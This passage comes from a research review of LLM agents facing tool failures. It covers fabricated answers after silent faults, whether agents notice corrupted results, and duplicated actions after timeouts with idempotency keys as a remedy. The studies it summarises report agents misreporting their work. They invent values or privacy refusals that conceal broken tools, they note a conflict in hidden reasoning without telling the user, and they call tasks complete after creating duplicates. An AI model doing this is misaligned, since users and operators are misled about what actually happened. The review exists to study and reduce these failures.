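Without a chain of thought, the agents were correct just as often, but when they failed they were less likely to admit it. Fabrication increased for every model and every fault. Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to silent ingestion, in which an agent without written reasoning loses the chance to note that a result looks incomplete before using it. Fabrication rose by 14 points for partial data and 12 for malformed output, compared with 8.3 overall, which partly supports their explanation. But it also rose for faults that come with an explicit error, where there was no hidden failure to detect. Writing out its reasoning therefore seems to help an agent decide what to do about a known failure as well as spot a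 hidden one. These results compare the same model with and without a chain of thought, rather than reasoning models with similar models that don't reason.

The honesty instruction had almost the opposite effect, turning some fabrications into honest failures with almost no loss of correct answers. It worked best when the agent had received a clear error. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% after denied permissions, from 13% to 7% after missing credentials, and from 14% to 10% after network errors. It didn't fall at all with partial data. The agent that reported $32,000 would have had no reason to change its answer, because it had obtained every row from a tool and treated those rows as the complete set.

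More specific wording can work much better when the fault is visible. Sethi and colleagues required the model to write either "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, and listed the kinds of result that should count as failures, such as an error, an empty result or unreadable text. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. However, the tool in their tests never returned a usable value, so a careful reader could always see the failure in the result. An agent that received half a sales table would probably write "OK", because the values it did receive would look usable.

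## Whether agents notice a failure that carries no error message

An instruction to be honest can't help an agent that hasn't noticed a failure. Kaynar and colleagues explained the wrong totals in their experiments this way, but they scored final answers, so they had to infer what the agents had noticed. Other researchers have tried to measure noticing directly. They agree that agents notice an explicit error far more often than a plausible wrong value. Their findings conflict on whether asking an agent to check its results helps and whether agents that reason for longer notice more.

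### The broken calculator

In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five language models a calculator that returned wrong answers. They generated 300 arithmetic problems, such as 9 × (20 + 7), and showed each model the problem with the calculator's output. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21 (a changed digit), 205 (an extra digit) or −25 (the wrong sign).

The models could solve many of these problems unaided, but with the broken calculator their accuracy fell as much as 47% below their best unaided result. They tended to copy the wrong output and make up a justification for it.

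Sun and colleagues added a short disclaimer to the prompt saying that the tool could be wrong and asking the model to verify its output. This raised the share of problems that OpenAI's GPT-3.5, reasoning step by step, answered correctly from 46% to 81%. The stronger GPT-4 improved less, from 86% to 89%.

The models did better when they only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. Half of the outputs were correct. Even without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the outputs correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79%. The larger models caught most of the errors even in problems they couldn't solve themselves. But when the smaller models received a warning, they started to reject correct outputs too, which wouldn't show up in a test that contains only faulty outputs.

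Whether a model noticed an error depended more on how different the digits looked than on the size of the error. For example, −123 is much further from 123 than 119 is, but it differs by only one character.

All five models are now obsolete, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) let 14 models run their own calculations in a code tool and altered the numbers it printed. On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. The rate was almost as high (33.5%) for problems they had already solved without the tool. With altered web search results, the rate was 68.0%. In a smaller version of the search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted the wrong answer about half the time.

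Six of the models adopted an altered number far more often when it came from the code tool (40.2% of runs) than when the user supplied it (1.8%) or when it appeared as background text in the prompt (3.8%). These conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model could call a tool. Still, Sun and colleagues had pasted the calculator's output into the prompt, so current models might pass their test easily and yet accept wrong output from a live tool too often.

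### Four faults in the middle of a task

An agent at work has more to keep track of than a single sum. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested agents on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated systems such as a file system, a trading account and a car's controls. In a typical task, the user makes five requests in turn. Kraishan made one tool call go wrong, once, in one of four ways:

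- The call timed out.
- The tool disappeared, and the agent received a message that it was unavailable.
- The tool rejected the call because one of its parameters had a new name.
- The call succeeded, but the agent received a corrupted result. For example, a number was 20% to 60% too high or too low, or a list had lost an item.

The first three are signalled failures and the corrupted result is a silent one. In a further set of trials nothing went wrong.

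The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary one from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without its thinking mode, DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They completed 1,920 trials, of which Kraishan analysed 1,694. The fault never occurred in the rest, usually because the agent didn't call the tool in question.

A language model assessed noticing by reading the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, then judging whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It was not told whether there had been a fault. Its judgments matched a human's in 85.9% of 92 trials. Kraishan measured replanning by whether the agent's next action differed from the one that had failed, and recovery by whether the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run with the same agent model.

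| Condition | Agent noticed a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Corrupted result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of failures that came with an error message overall. The rates for the three types of fault were almost identical, although the faults call for different responses (a retry, another tool, or a rewritten call). This suggests that agents were reacting to the error message itself.

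The 58.8% for corrupted results overstates how well agents detect silent failures, because agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials in which the call had succeeded. If they reported problems for unrelated reasons just as often after a corrupted result, they noticed the corruption in about 44% of the trials in which they had no other reason to report a problem. The same calculation gives 88% for signalled failures.

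A missed corruption isn't always the agent's fault. An agent can tell that something is wrong if a car's fuel level exceeds the size of its tank, or if a list is shorter than it was a moment ago. But if a share price comes back 20% too high and the agent has seen no other price, nothing in the result reveals the error. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error channel and not to the content of what a tool returns. That probably explains part of the 58.8%, but the figure also includes cases where the agent had no evidence that anything was wrong.

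Among trials with the same fault, agents that noticed a problem recovered somewhat more often than those that didn't, although differences between the models account for part of this. Across all faults combined, agents reached the expected end state in 55.6% of trials when they noticed a problem and 55.7% when they didn't. The combined figures don't show the difference because agents noticed corrupted results least often, and those results seldom changed the end state.

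A corrupted result rarely changed the end state because an agent often only reads a value and passes it on. If an agent tells a driver that the tank is half full when it is nearly empty, the simulated car is still in the correct state, so the trial counts as a recovery even though the driver could run out of fuel.

### Why one successful run is a poor comparison

Two runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time when there was no fault. A model's output is partly random, and a small difference early in a task can lead to different actions later. Kraishan also required every recorded detail to match, so two runs could count as different just because the agent worded a support ticket differently.

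Because of this variation, a timeout may not be the reason an agent's run ended differently from an earlier run of the same task. In Kraishan's data, 40.4% of the trials with a timeout ended in a different state from the comparison run, and so did 36.7% of the trials with no fault. The gap of 3.7 points is small enough to be chance. An investigator who assumed that fault-free runs always end the same way would have blamed the timeout in all 40.4%.

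Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly changed the outcome, raising the share of trials with different end states from 36.7% to 60.1%. Part of that increase may come from the choice of trials, because the missing-tool figure leaves out the 29% in which the agent never called the missing tool. Even if the whole increase is real, it doesn't show which trials ended differently because of the missing tool, since more than a third of trials would probably have ended differently with every tool in place.

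The strength of the evidence also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking reached the same state in 84.4% of paired fault-free runs, so a different outcome after a fault gives some reason to suspect the fault. For both DeepSeek models and the reasoning version of Qwen3, the figure was 41.7%, so a different outcome is very weak evidence that the fault caused it. For those models, an investigator needs either many runs with and without the fault, or a record of what the call returned and what the agent did with it.

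### Unusable results with a success status

Sethi and colleagues studied failures that an agent can usually see if it reads the result. They wrote 1,024 test items about 16 fictional internal systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a medical database. Each item asks for one exact value. The model must call a tool to get it, and the tool returns the same unusable result every time the model retries.

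Suppose a user asks for an account balance, and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues sort the agent's possible replies into four groups.

| Label | Example of a reply |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned an unreadable value, so I can't give you the balance. |
| Unfaithful refusal | I'm not able to look up account balances. |
| Hedged answer | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but this may be an error. |
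| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30. *Or:* The balance is #Zx!!. |

The refusal is unfaithful because the tool is meant for looking up balances. Fabrications and unfaithful refusals are both counted as "dishonest" replies. Models hedged in only one answer in 5,111.

The main results cover 688 items. In the other 336, the user asks for something outside the tool's stated purpose, so a reply like "I can't look that up" may be true. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt telling it to base its answer on the value that the tool returned, gave dishonest replies at these rates:

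| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, for lack of permission | ok | 45.3% |
| Garbled value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |

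The average was 14.10%, and it was still 10.17% when the prompt contained no instruction about tool output. Three other models also fabricated more often when instructed to rely on the tool than without that instruction.

The result for redacted values is striking because the agents in RetryRealistic usually admitted failure when they lacked permission. The operating system gave those agents an explicit error when it refused access, whereas a service that redacts a value reports success and puts a placeholder where the value should be.

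However, the 45.3% figure may overstate how bad the behaviour is, because a model that repeats the placeholder, as in "The balance is [REDACTED]", counts as a fabricator. That reply doesn't mislead the user about the amount, but it leaves them to work out that the agent lacked permission.

The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the status. The results marked "error" contained no value, while the redacted and garbled ones had something in its place that the model could repeat. Cut-off results had an "ok" status too, and the model was dishonest about only 3.5% of them. A cleaner test would send the same "[REDACTED]" result once with "ok" and once with "error".

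An earlier study, Singh's *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), found a much higher rate. Singh sent empty, malformed and incomplete tool results to four older models and classed 56.6% of their replies as fabrications. Singh's definition of fabrication probably explains part of the gap. Singh counted a reply as a fabrication if it said no profile was available for a user when the tool had returned no data, because the model had presented a failed lookup as a finding.

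Singh also showed that a well-meant instruction can hide the cause of a failure. A prompt that told the models to prioritise privacy and data security raised invented policy refusals from 1 in 396 replies to 15 in 380. In one case, a tool failed to return a patient's allergy history, and the model's reply cited privacy and security protocols as the reason. The behaviour was rare even with this prompt, but an operator who reads such a reply will probably think an access rule worked as intended and won't look for a broken service.

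### The missing instruction in agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on a framework, a ready-made harness with its own default prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the default prompts of nine frameworks in production use. None of the prompts included instructions for how the model should respond if a tool failed or produced nothing usable. The audit covered only prompts, so a framework's code may still catch some bad results before the model reads them.

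They then tested three of these prompts. The rate of dishonest replies was 24.67% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 12.06% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt also required a final answer most firmly. The first two rates come from a simpler procedure, in which the model received a prepared tool result in a single turn, so they aren't strictly comparable with the third.

The most effective remedy was the required status line, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Sethi and colleagues compared it with two plainer instructions on the same 688 items.

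| Change to the prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| None | 14.10% |
| Add an instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| Replace the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify the result | 4.51% |
| Add the required status line | 0.87% |

With the status line, 92 replies changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. The status line also helped in the three frameworks, though less. On domains that the researchers hadn't used to choose the remedy, CrewAI's rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09%. Across all domains, LlamaIndex's rate fell to 3.56% and smolagents' to 5.81%.

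Sethi and colleagues argue that the line works because it names a failure state, which gives the model an alternative to answering. A model told only to verify may find a problem and still supply a value. This explanation is plausible, but the instruction's list of results that count as failures closely matches the failure types in the benchmark. The researchers tested the line on new domains but not on new types of failure, so the list may explain much of the line's effect.

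A harness can also read the status line without interpreting the answer. When the model wrote "FAILED", at least 99.69% of its replies were honest. When it left the line out, nearly half of its replies contained fabrications, so the harness can treat a missing line as a warning.

The benchmark can't show how often the line would make a model reject good data. Every result in it was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored perfectly. Some small models began to reject a working calculator, which is a reason to measure this rate before relying on the line.

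### Why asking for a check worked in one study and not in another

Kraishan also tried prompting the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. This made no difference. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 60.6% of corrupted results without the prompt and 59.6% with it.

In Sethi and colleagues' comparison, a plain instruction to verify cut dishonest replies from 14.10% to 6.54%, more than half of the improvement achieved by a mandatory status line. Wording therefore can't fully explain why a vague request failed and the status line worked, and the experiments differ in several other ways.

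| | Sun and colleagues | Kraishan | Sethi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One arithmetic problem | Several requests, with many calls | One value from one tool |
| Silent fault | A wrong number | A plausible change to a real result | Usually a visibly unusable result |
| How the agent could detect it | Redo the sum | Compare earlier results or call again | Read the result |
| What the researchers measured | Whether the answer was correct | What the agent wrote after the result | Whether the final answer was honest |
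| Effect of asking for a check | Large for weaker models | None | Dishonest replies fell by more than half |

Whether an agent notices such a failure probably depends most on the evidence available to it. A model that rechecks its data will see that "[REDACTED]" isn't a balance, but a share price that is 20% too high will still look ordinary. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, likewise found that letting agents answer "cannot be determined" helped only when they had evidence of the fault.

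Kraishan suggests another reason, that a general instruction has less effect when the agent is in the middle of a task and has a plan to follow. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against this. Its tasks took between 5 and 15 steps, and a more detailed prompt still helped. The prompt warned that tools might fail, described what usable data looks like, and allowed the agent to stop and report which step had failed. When a silent fault affected a single call, this prompt raised the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.75% to 27.75%.

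Many of the silent faults in that study were absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock, so a careful reader could spot them. But the prompt didn't help every model. MiniMax-M2.7 succeeded in 9.50% of these tasks without it and 9.25% with it. Kraishan's null result is therefore weak evidence about prompts in general, because it comes from only one model family.

Checking a wrong result helps only if the agent then rejects it. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered tool results but left the source data intact, and recorded separately whether agents checked a result and whether they adopted it. Some agents made a fresh check and still adopted the wrong answer, especially when the check also returned altered data. When only the first result was wrong, running the agent a second time helped, even without an instruction to verify. A prompt that appears to make an agent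 more careful may therefore only have led it to make another call. Extra calls can't explain why the status line worked, because every retry in the status-line experiment returned the same unusable result.

### Whether deliberation helps

Across 450 matched pairs of trials with a fault, Kraishan found that reasoning models noticed a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family. The reasoning models replanned 10.4 points more often, and there was no reliable difference in recovery. Yet Kaynar and colleagues had found that agents fabricated more when they couldn't write out their reasoning.

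The two experiments compared different things. Kaynar and colleagues removed written reasoning from agents that normally used it. Kraishan told all the agents to work step by step, so even the ordinary models could reason in writing before they acted. The reasoning models also had a separate thinking phase, so Kraishan's result concerns the value of additional thinking.

The two studies also measured different things. Kaynar and colleagues compared final answers with the truth, while Kraishan counted a problem as noticed only if the agent mentioned it. Kraishan's measure could therefore miss problems that a reasoning model recognised in its thinking phase but didn't mention afterwards.

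There is good evidence that agents can notice a failure that carries no error message and still not tell the user. Yang, Song and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 thinking models in runs where the models gave the code tool's altered number as their answer. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and contained the correct number in 64% to 73%. Across all 14 models and both the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated altered content warned the user.

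The thinking versions of Qwen3 also adopted the code tool's altered numbers less often than the ordinary versions (19.2% against 37.9% for the larger model, and 39.4% against 52.2% for the smaller one). In Kraishan's study, Qwen3 had the largest drop in noticing, at 16.6 points. The simplest way to reconcile these results is that the thinking version of Qwen3 noticed more than it reported.

The increase in replanning is hard to interpret too. Kraishan counted any next action that differed from the failed call as replanning. An agent that accepts a corrupted result will normally go on to its next step, so it counts as having replanned. Repeating the same call doesn't count, though it is often the right response to a timeout. A higher rate of replanning therefore doesn't show that an agent adapted better, and some of the increase may come from agents that noticed nothing.

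The drop in noticing failures is clear only for Qwen3. For Claude, whether the drop is clear depends on the statistical method, and for DeepSeek it could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek's R1 also sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

Step-by-step reasoning can also cause false alarms. With the broken calculator, it helped all five models reach the correct answer, but it made three of them less accurate when they only had to accept or reject the output. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 79% to 70%. Sun and colleagues traced most of the errors to models miscopying the problem into their reasoning and then rejecting a correct result.

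Investigators may need the agent's reasoning to explain a bad answer. If the harness logs only the tool result and the final message, an agent that repeated a wrong number appears to have believed the tool's result. The reasoning may show that the agent had worked out the correct number and reported the wrong one anyway. In that case the tool failed, but the agent also made a bad decision about what to tell the user.

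## Timeouts and retries: the Limbo experiments on duplicated actions

An agent can safely repeat a search that times out, but repeating a refund that times out may pay the customer twice, and not repeating it may leave the customer unpaid. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle this choice. The best models almost never duplicated an action when a quick check could show that it had already happened. But when the first request was still on its way, they usually checked, found nothing and sent it again, and more than half of these cases ended in a duplicate. A better model helps only somewhat in these cases, while a small change to the tool prevents most of the duplicates.

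### What a timeout can hide

Suppose the shop's agent asks the payment service for a refund and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request, and no money moved. Or the service may have made the refund and the network lost the reply. The agent can't tell these apart, because it gets no reply in either case. The request may also be waiting in a queue, and the service will carry it out after the agent has stopped waiting (a late commit). If the agent asked for several refunds in one batch, the service may have made only some of them before the connection broke.

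| What happened to the request | What the agent receives | What happens if the agent sends it again |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran. | Timeout | The customer gets one refund. |
| It ran, but the reply got lost. | Timeout | The customer gets two refunds. |
| It is still in flight. | Timeout | The customer gets two refunds once the first request runs. |
| Half of a batch ran. | Timeout | Half of the customers get two refunds. |

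A server error such as code 500 can be just as ambiguous, because a service may fail after making the refund but before confirming it.

Double delivery can duplicate an action without causing an error. Some systems resend a message until the receiver confirms it, so a service can receive one request twice and act on both copies. The agent gets an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate.

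Users have reported similar problems with deployed agents. *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a question on the forum of the voice-agent platform LiveKit, describes an agent that told its user the calendar tool had failed although the tool had created the events. The developer had set one time limit to 30 seconds, but a second limit also applied. In *Book_Appointment tool calls fired in a single LLM turn after streaming timeout*, a user of the phone-agent platform Retell AI reports that an agent requested the same appointment five times in one turn, and four of the bookings succeeded. In that case, the timeout affected the model's output rather than the booking tool.

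According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is relatively simple to perform an action at most once, by sending a single request, or at least once, by repeating the request until a confirmation arrives. Performing it exactly once is harder.

### The experiments

Li built Limbo, a sandbox with six simulated services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. In one task, the agent has to announce a software release on two platforms, open a ticket with links to the posts and email a summary. Limbo can make one of these actions go wrong in any of twelve ways. It keeps a ledger of everything the services actually did, and a program compares the ledger with the task. A second charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

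The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a human operator for help. In its final report, it can list actions whose outcome it isn't sure of. Li tested nine models in a minimal harness and some of them also in three production harnesses (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes Agent and Codex CLI), for a total of 25,930 episodes.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates, six frontier models | Duplicates, two weaker models |
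|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the agent got a timeout. | 0.5% | 18% |
| It ran, but the agent got a server error. | 8% | 47% |
| It was still in flight after the timeout. | 56% | about 70% |
| The service received it twice. | 74% | 75% |

The ninth model, GPT-4.1, completed only 87% of its planned episodes, so Li left it out of the pooled figures.

When the request had never run, agents completed the task in 99% of episodes and created duplicates in only 0.6%, so the frontier models did not achieve the 0.5% by refusing to retry. Agents usually checked whether the action had already happened, and repeated it only if they found no sign of it.

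The models were this careful partly because every task ended with a request that each action happen exactly once. Without that request, duplicates rose from 29% to 51% for weaker models in the cases that a check could resolve, and from 4% to 7% for frontier models. Most real instructions don't include such a reminder, so the 0.5% is probably close to a best case.

In 90% of episodes with a duplicated action, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading that report would have had no reason to look for a second charge or email.

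### How a careful retry creates a duplicate

In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a release on LinkedIn. Its first request timed out but was still in flight.

| Time | What the agent did | What it received | Posts on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Sent the post | Timeout | 0 |
| After the timeout | Listed the recent posts | A list without the new post | 0 |
| Straight after that | Sent the post again | Success | 1 |
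| 90 seconds | Nothing | Nothing | 2 |

The agent then listed the posts again, opened the ticket, sent the email and reported that it had finished. The company announced its release twice, even though the agent had done what a cautious engineer would probably recommend.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the action still created a duplicate. Nearly all were using a service that displays new items late. Limbo's email service can take two minutes to show a message in the Sent folder. Suppose an email request times out after 30 seconds. The agent waits the documented two minutes, checks the folder at 150 seconds, finds nothing and resends the email. But the first message went out at 90 seconds, so it may not appear until 210 seconds. These agents had allowed for the display delay but not for the time the request took to go through.

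Duplicate rates ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In the same LinkedIn task, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator instead of posting again, and the announcement appeared once. When agents never repeated the action, duplicates occurred in only 1% of 84 episodes.

Asking for help is easier in Limbo than in most companies. Limbo's operator can see what every service did and answers truthfully after 15 simulated minutes, long after a request delayed by 90 seconds has arrived. A real operator might see only the same empty list as the agent and tell it to go ahead.

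Li also found a lower duplicate rate for actions that agents couldn't look up (13%) than for other actions without protection against repeats (about 30%). Agents that couldn't check asked the operator in 87% of cases, while those that could check trusted the result, even though it couldn't show a request still in progress. The evidence is limited because only one platform in Limbo had no list of posts, but it suggests that an unreliable check can be worse than none if someone knowledgeable is available to ask.

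### Why checking can't guarantee a single execution

Li proves that an agent can't solve late commits just by checking more carefully. The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout, one in which the request never ran and one in which it will run later. The agent can base its decisions only on what it observes, and repeating the request in the second situation creates a second effect.

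1. If the request never ran, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within some time T, such as ten minutes.
2. Now suppose the first request is still in flight and will run after 15 minutes.
3. During the first ten minutes, every check gives the same result as it would if the request had never run.
4. The agent therefore behaves in the same way and sends the request again within those ten minutes.
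5. The first request runs at 15 minutes, and the action has now happened twice.

Increasing T doesn't solve the problem, because a delay can still exceed it. If the service displays new items late, the agent remains unable to tell the two situations apart for even longer. Choosing at random whether to retry doesn't help either, because the agent would have the same chance of retrying in both situations.

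The proof leaves two options. If the service guarantees that no request stays in flight for more than, say, two minutes, the agent can wait two minutes plus any display delay, check once and then decide safely. But few services document such a limit. The other option is to accept that the agent won't always finish the task, and will sometimes report that the outcome is unknown or ask someone who can find out.

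### How idempotency keys solve the problem

An idempotency key is an identifier that the caller attaches to a request. The service stores the key with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the service returns the stored outcome instead of repeating the action.

Suppose a service carries out each key at most once, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Li proves that an agent can then get exactly one execution by repeating the request with the same key until it receives a confirmation:

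- The action happens at most once because every copy of the request has the same key, including a copy still in flight or one that the network delivered twice.
- The action happens at least once because the agent keeps trying until the service confirms it.

If Claude's two LinkedIn requests had shared a key, the service would have ignored the first one when it arrived at 90 seconds.

In the original version of Limbo, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. Li then created a version in which every action that could cause duplicates accepted keys. Four models attempted the same tasks in both versions.

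| What happened to the request | Duplicates with few keys available | Duplicates with keys on every such action |
|---|---|---|
| It ran, but the agent got a timeout. | 9% | 4% |
| It ran, but the agent got a server error. | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in flight after the timeout. | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch ran. | 25% | 0% |
| The service received it twice. | 74% | 7% |

Agents used a key in 98% of these episodes without extra software to attach it. The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. None of the 432 late-commit retries with the original key created a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first request had no key, 68% created a duplicate. In two others, the agent invented a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created duplicates. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the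 model supplies.

Deciding what counts as the same action is harder. In the Retell AI case, each of the five booking calls had its own identifier, so keys based on those identifiers would have allowed all five. Keys based on the content of the request would have stopped four of them. But a customer may want to place two identical orders, and content-based keys would merge those into one.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that attaching keys helps little if the service ignores them. The study tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, on workflows in which the reply to a successful action got lost. Among tasks that the agent could complete when no fault occurred, it recovered in 33% when the harness attached keys but only some services supported them. When every service supported them, it recovered in 97%, with no duplicates.

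Keys also failed when a complex action stopped halfway, because a key that only prevents repeats doesn't repair half-done work. In four workflows, agents with keys never recovered from such a fault. In one, the version-control program Git had left a lock file that blocked further attempts. Limbo had no duplicates from half-finished batches because its services could resume a batch under the same key, as Li's proof requires.

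Real services also limit how long a key works. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* allows keys to be deleted once they are at least 24 hours old, and reusing a deleted key creates a new request. In *Idempotent requests* from Chargebee, a billing service, the limit is only 30 minutes. An agent that waits for human approval and retries the next morning may therefore have no protection against duplicating the action. Google's guidance for its own interfaces, *Request identification*, makes request identifiers optional, so a developer has to check whether a particular action supports them.

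Stripe's older interface also returns the original response to every retry, even if that response was a server error. An agent that keeps using the same key will keep receiving the error, and may try a new key. That would remove the protection against duplicates while the outcome of the first request is still unclear. Stripe's newer interface tries to finish failed work when the caller retries.

### Waiting compared with keys

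Waiting is a reasonable alternative if the delay is short and known. Li tested a harness that intercepts a repeated action, waits for a set time after the original request, and then checks whether the action has happened. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one execution in 99% of episodes, but a one-minute wait did so in only 43%. Agents using keys achieved 91%, because they sometimes used the keys wrongly.

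Li then varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours.

| Method | Exactly one execution | Average simulated time per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No added protection | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every action that could cause duplicates | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

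Even an hour's wait was too short for 18% of the delays. Li chose this range of delays rather than measuring it in real services, so the exact percentages wouldn't apply to a real payment system. But any fixed wait would still fail when a request takes longer.

### Retries hidden from the agent

An agent may duplicate an action without deciding to retry it. Some client software automatically repeats a request after a timeout or server error, and the model receives only the final result. When Li added such software, with up to three retries, the share of faulted episodes in which the action ran exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

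These retries prevent the frontier models from using their main strength. If the reply to a payment gets lost, a careful agent would look for the payment before trying again, but the software has already sent a second one. The agent then receives a success message, and its transcript shows one call and one success, as it would if the agent had paid once. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of each attempt the software made.

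### How much depends on the model, the harness and the tool

Li estimated how much of the variation in duplicates depended on the model, the type of fault and the tool's contract. The contract covers whether a tool accepts keys, whether its actions are harmless to repeat, and how reliably the agent can check them. Li calculated these shares separately for faults that an immediate check can resolve, such as a lost reply, and for faults that it can't resolve (late commits and double deliveries).

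| Factor | Share when a check can resolve the fault | Share when a check can't resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 53% | 8% |
| Tool contract | 30% | 81% |
| Type of fault | 18% | 10% |

These are shares of the variation that Li's statistical model could explain, and they depend on which AI models and tools Li tested. Li added the split after planning the study. In the original analysis, which combined all the faults, the AI model accounted for only 9%. The split is still informative because the combined figure doesn't show how much the AI model matters when checking works.

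A duplicate suggests that the agent was careless if the reply got lost and the agent could have found the completed action. If the network delivered the request twice, the agent usually made no mistake, unless it could have attached a key and didn't. Under double delivery, every model in the main group had a duplicate rate of 74% or 75%.

The harness explained 3% of the variation when a check could resolve the fault, and none when it couldn't. With the same models, duplicate rates were between 27% and 30% for the three production harnesses and 26% for the minimal one. But Li gave all the harnesses the same instructions and restricted them to the same tools where possible, which removed some of their usual differences. The hidden retries show that a single harness setting can have a large effect.

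### When a retry is justified

We can't judge a retry only by its result. An agent that repeats a payment without checking will do no harm if the first request happened to get lost. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, therefore assess whether the agent had good grounds for the retry, separately from what happened next. They consider a retry justified in either of two situations:

- The service guarantees that repeating the same request with the chosen key won't have a second effect.
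- The evidence shows that the original request has ended without taking effect and can't take effect later.

An ordinary search that finds nothing doesn't meet the second condition, because the request may still be in flight or may have run without appearing in the search yet. RetryBench records one decision by the model and works out its result in each situation that fits the evidence. The numbers below show how many times the action happens in total.

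| Decision after an empty search | Justified retry? | The request never ran | It is still in flight | It ran but isn't visible yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with another key or none | No | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait or report the outcome as unknown | Not a retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stop and report success | Not a retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An unjustified retry produces the right result in the first situation, and stopping after wrongly assuming success produces it in the other two. A test with only one of these situations could reward whichever mistake happens to work there.

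Liu and colleagues saw such lucky results in an experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model. They gave the model the original request's key and explained exactly how keys worked. When the prompt contained no other key, the model reused the right one in all 40 trials. When the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key", it used the right key in only 10 trials, used the invalid one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Across the three possible situations, the 11 unjustified retries led to 22 duplicates and 11 correct results. When the label was "Alternative key string", the model used the right key in 39 of 40 trials.

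Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, chose the right key every time. The experiment shows that a misleading label can cause an error even when the prompt contains both the correct key and the rules. It covered four software tasks with the models' reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show how often agents confuse keys in practice.

An agent may also act differently over a longer task than it does in a single decision. In another RetryBench test, GPT-5.6 Sol left the outcome unresolved in all 128 trials. In Limbo, a model with the same name created duplicates in 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differed, but an agent that declines to retry at one step can still retry several steps later.

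By this rule, Claude's second LinkedIn post was unjustified when Claude sent it, and would have been even if the first post had never appeared. That seems harsh, because the rule ignores how likely a duplicate is and how much harm it would do. If late commits are rare and an extra post is easy to delete, retrying after an empty search may be sensible. Retrying a large bank transfer usually isn't. Under the rule, a retry is unjustified if the evidence didn't show it was safe, so an unjustified retry isn't always a bad choice.

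Agents can also err by doing too little. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models an unclear reply to an action, such as a booking. In 235 of the 310 runs where the agent received such a reply, it did not successfully check or repeat the action, and most of these agents submitted their work anyway. Agents reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs if the action had taken effect, but in only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. These models were generally weaker than those in Limbo, and three of the 15 completed no tasks under normal conditions. Still, a test that counted only duplicates would have given many of these agents a good score even though they left the work undone.

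### Checking before every retry

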